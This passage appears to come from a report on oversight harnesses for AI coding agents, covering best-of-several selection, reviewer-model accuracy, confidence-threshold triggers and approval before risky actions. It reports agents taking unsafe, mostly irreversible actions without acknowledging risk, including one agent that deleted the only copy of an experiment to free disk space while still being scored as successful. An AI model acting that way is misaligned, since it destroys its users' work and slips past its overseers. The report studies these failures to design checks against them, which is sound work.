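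| Benchmark | One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The gain on software issues is small, since a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash already reached 76.8%. Scout has only four billion parameters and takes little compute to run, but the harness needs several complete attempts to choose from (five per task on Terminal-Bench and about three on SWE-bench). Choosing the best attempt also doesn't show that it is good enough to submit.

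General-purpose models were unreliable at deciding whether a single run had failed. In a set of software runs, 51% of which had failed, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failures. Anyone building a harness should therefore test a reviewer model on runs with known results before relying on its verdicts.

### Choosing checks for one coding episode

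The harness should always run some checks, however confident the agent is, even when the agent in the login example has edited the code, passed its one test and stated 95% confidence. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. On software tasks, agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, but they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed.

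The harness should therefore run the full test suite after the last edit, which would reveal the two broken password-reset tests. It should also run any failing test on the original code, so that the agent can't dismiss a new failure as an old one. Finally, it should compare the agent's report with the log. These checks need few or no model calls, though a slow test suite can still add a lot of time.

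Other checks should depend on how much damage a mistake could do. Spending about 50 cents on a fresh bug-finding review is easy to justify for login code, where a fault can lock users out or let strangers in, but probably not for a spelling correction. An agent should need approval before it deletes data or changes a live database. In an audit of agent runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, so requiring approval only when it expressed doubt would rarely have helped. One agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space, and the benchmark still scored its run as solved.

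Low confidence can serve as an additional trigger, but the harness must decide when to use it and where to set the threshold. Li and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged runs that fail) and recall (the share of failing runs that the trigger flags) for two thresholds on research tasks. About 62% of the runs failed, so the last three columns follow approximately for every 100 runs:

| When and threshold | Precision | Recall | Failures caught | Failures missed | Good runs interrupted |
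|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| Halfway, below 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 60 | 2 | 33 |
| At the end, below 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 29 | 33 | 2 |
| At the end, below 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 47 | 15 | 6 |

Halfway through a run, the 0.9 threshold misses almost no failures, but only because it interrupts 93 of the 100 runs. At the end, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 catches about 18 more failures and interrupts four or five more good runs. Even then, about a third of the runs it lets through are wrong, because the agent was confident in them.

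Needless interruptions are a bigger problem for a more reliable agent. If only 20% of runs failed, and the trigger caught failures and interrupted good runs at the same rates as before, applying the 0.9 threshold at the end would flag about 15 failures and 14 good runs per 100, so nearly half of the interruptions would be needless. The 0.8 threshold would flag about nine failures and three good runs. A sensible compromise would be to start an automatic review or a fresh attempt below 0.9, and to involve a person only below 0.8 or when the second attempt also fails. A coding harness would need to set these thresholds from its own past episodes.

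The login patch wouldn't set off either trigger, because the agent is 95% confident. The full test suite would stop the patch instead, and the agent could then repair the password reset. If the tests still failed after a fresh attempt from the original files, the harness should hand the task to the maintainer with the failing tests and a list of what the agent tried. Even if every test passes, the agent should ask the maintainer whether password-reset links sent before the update must keep working.
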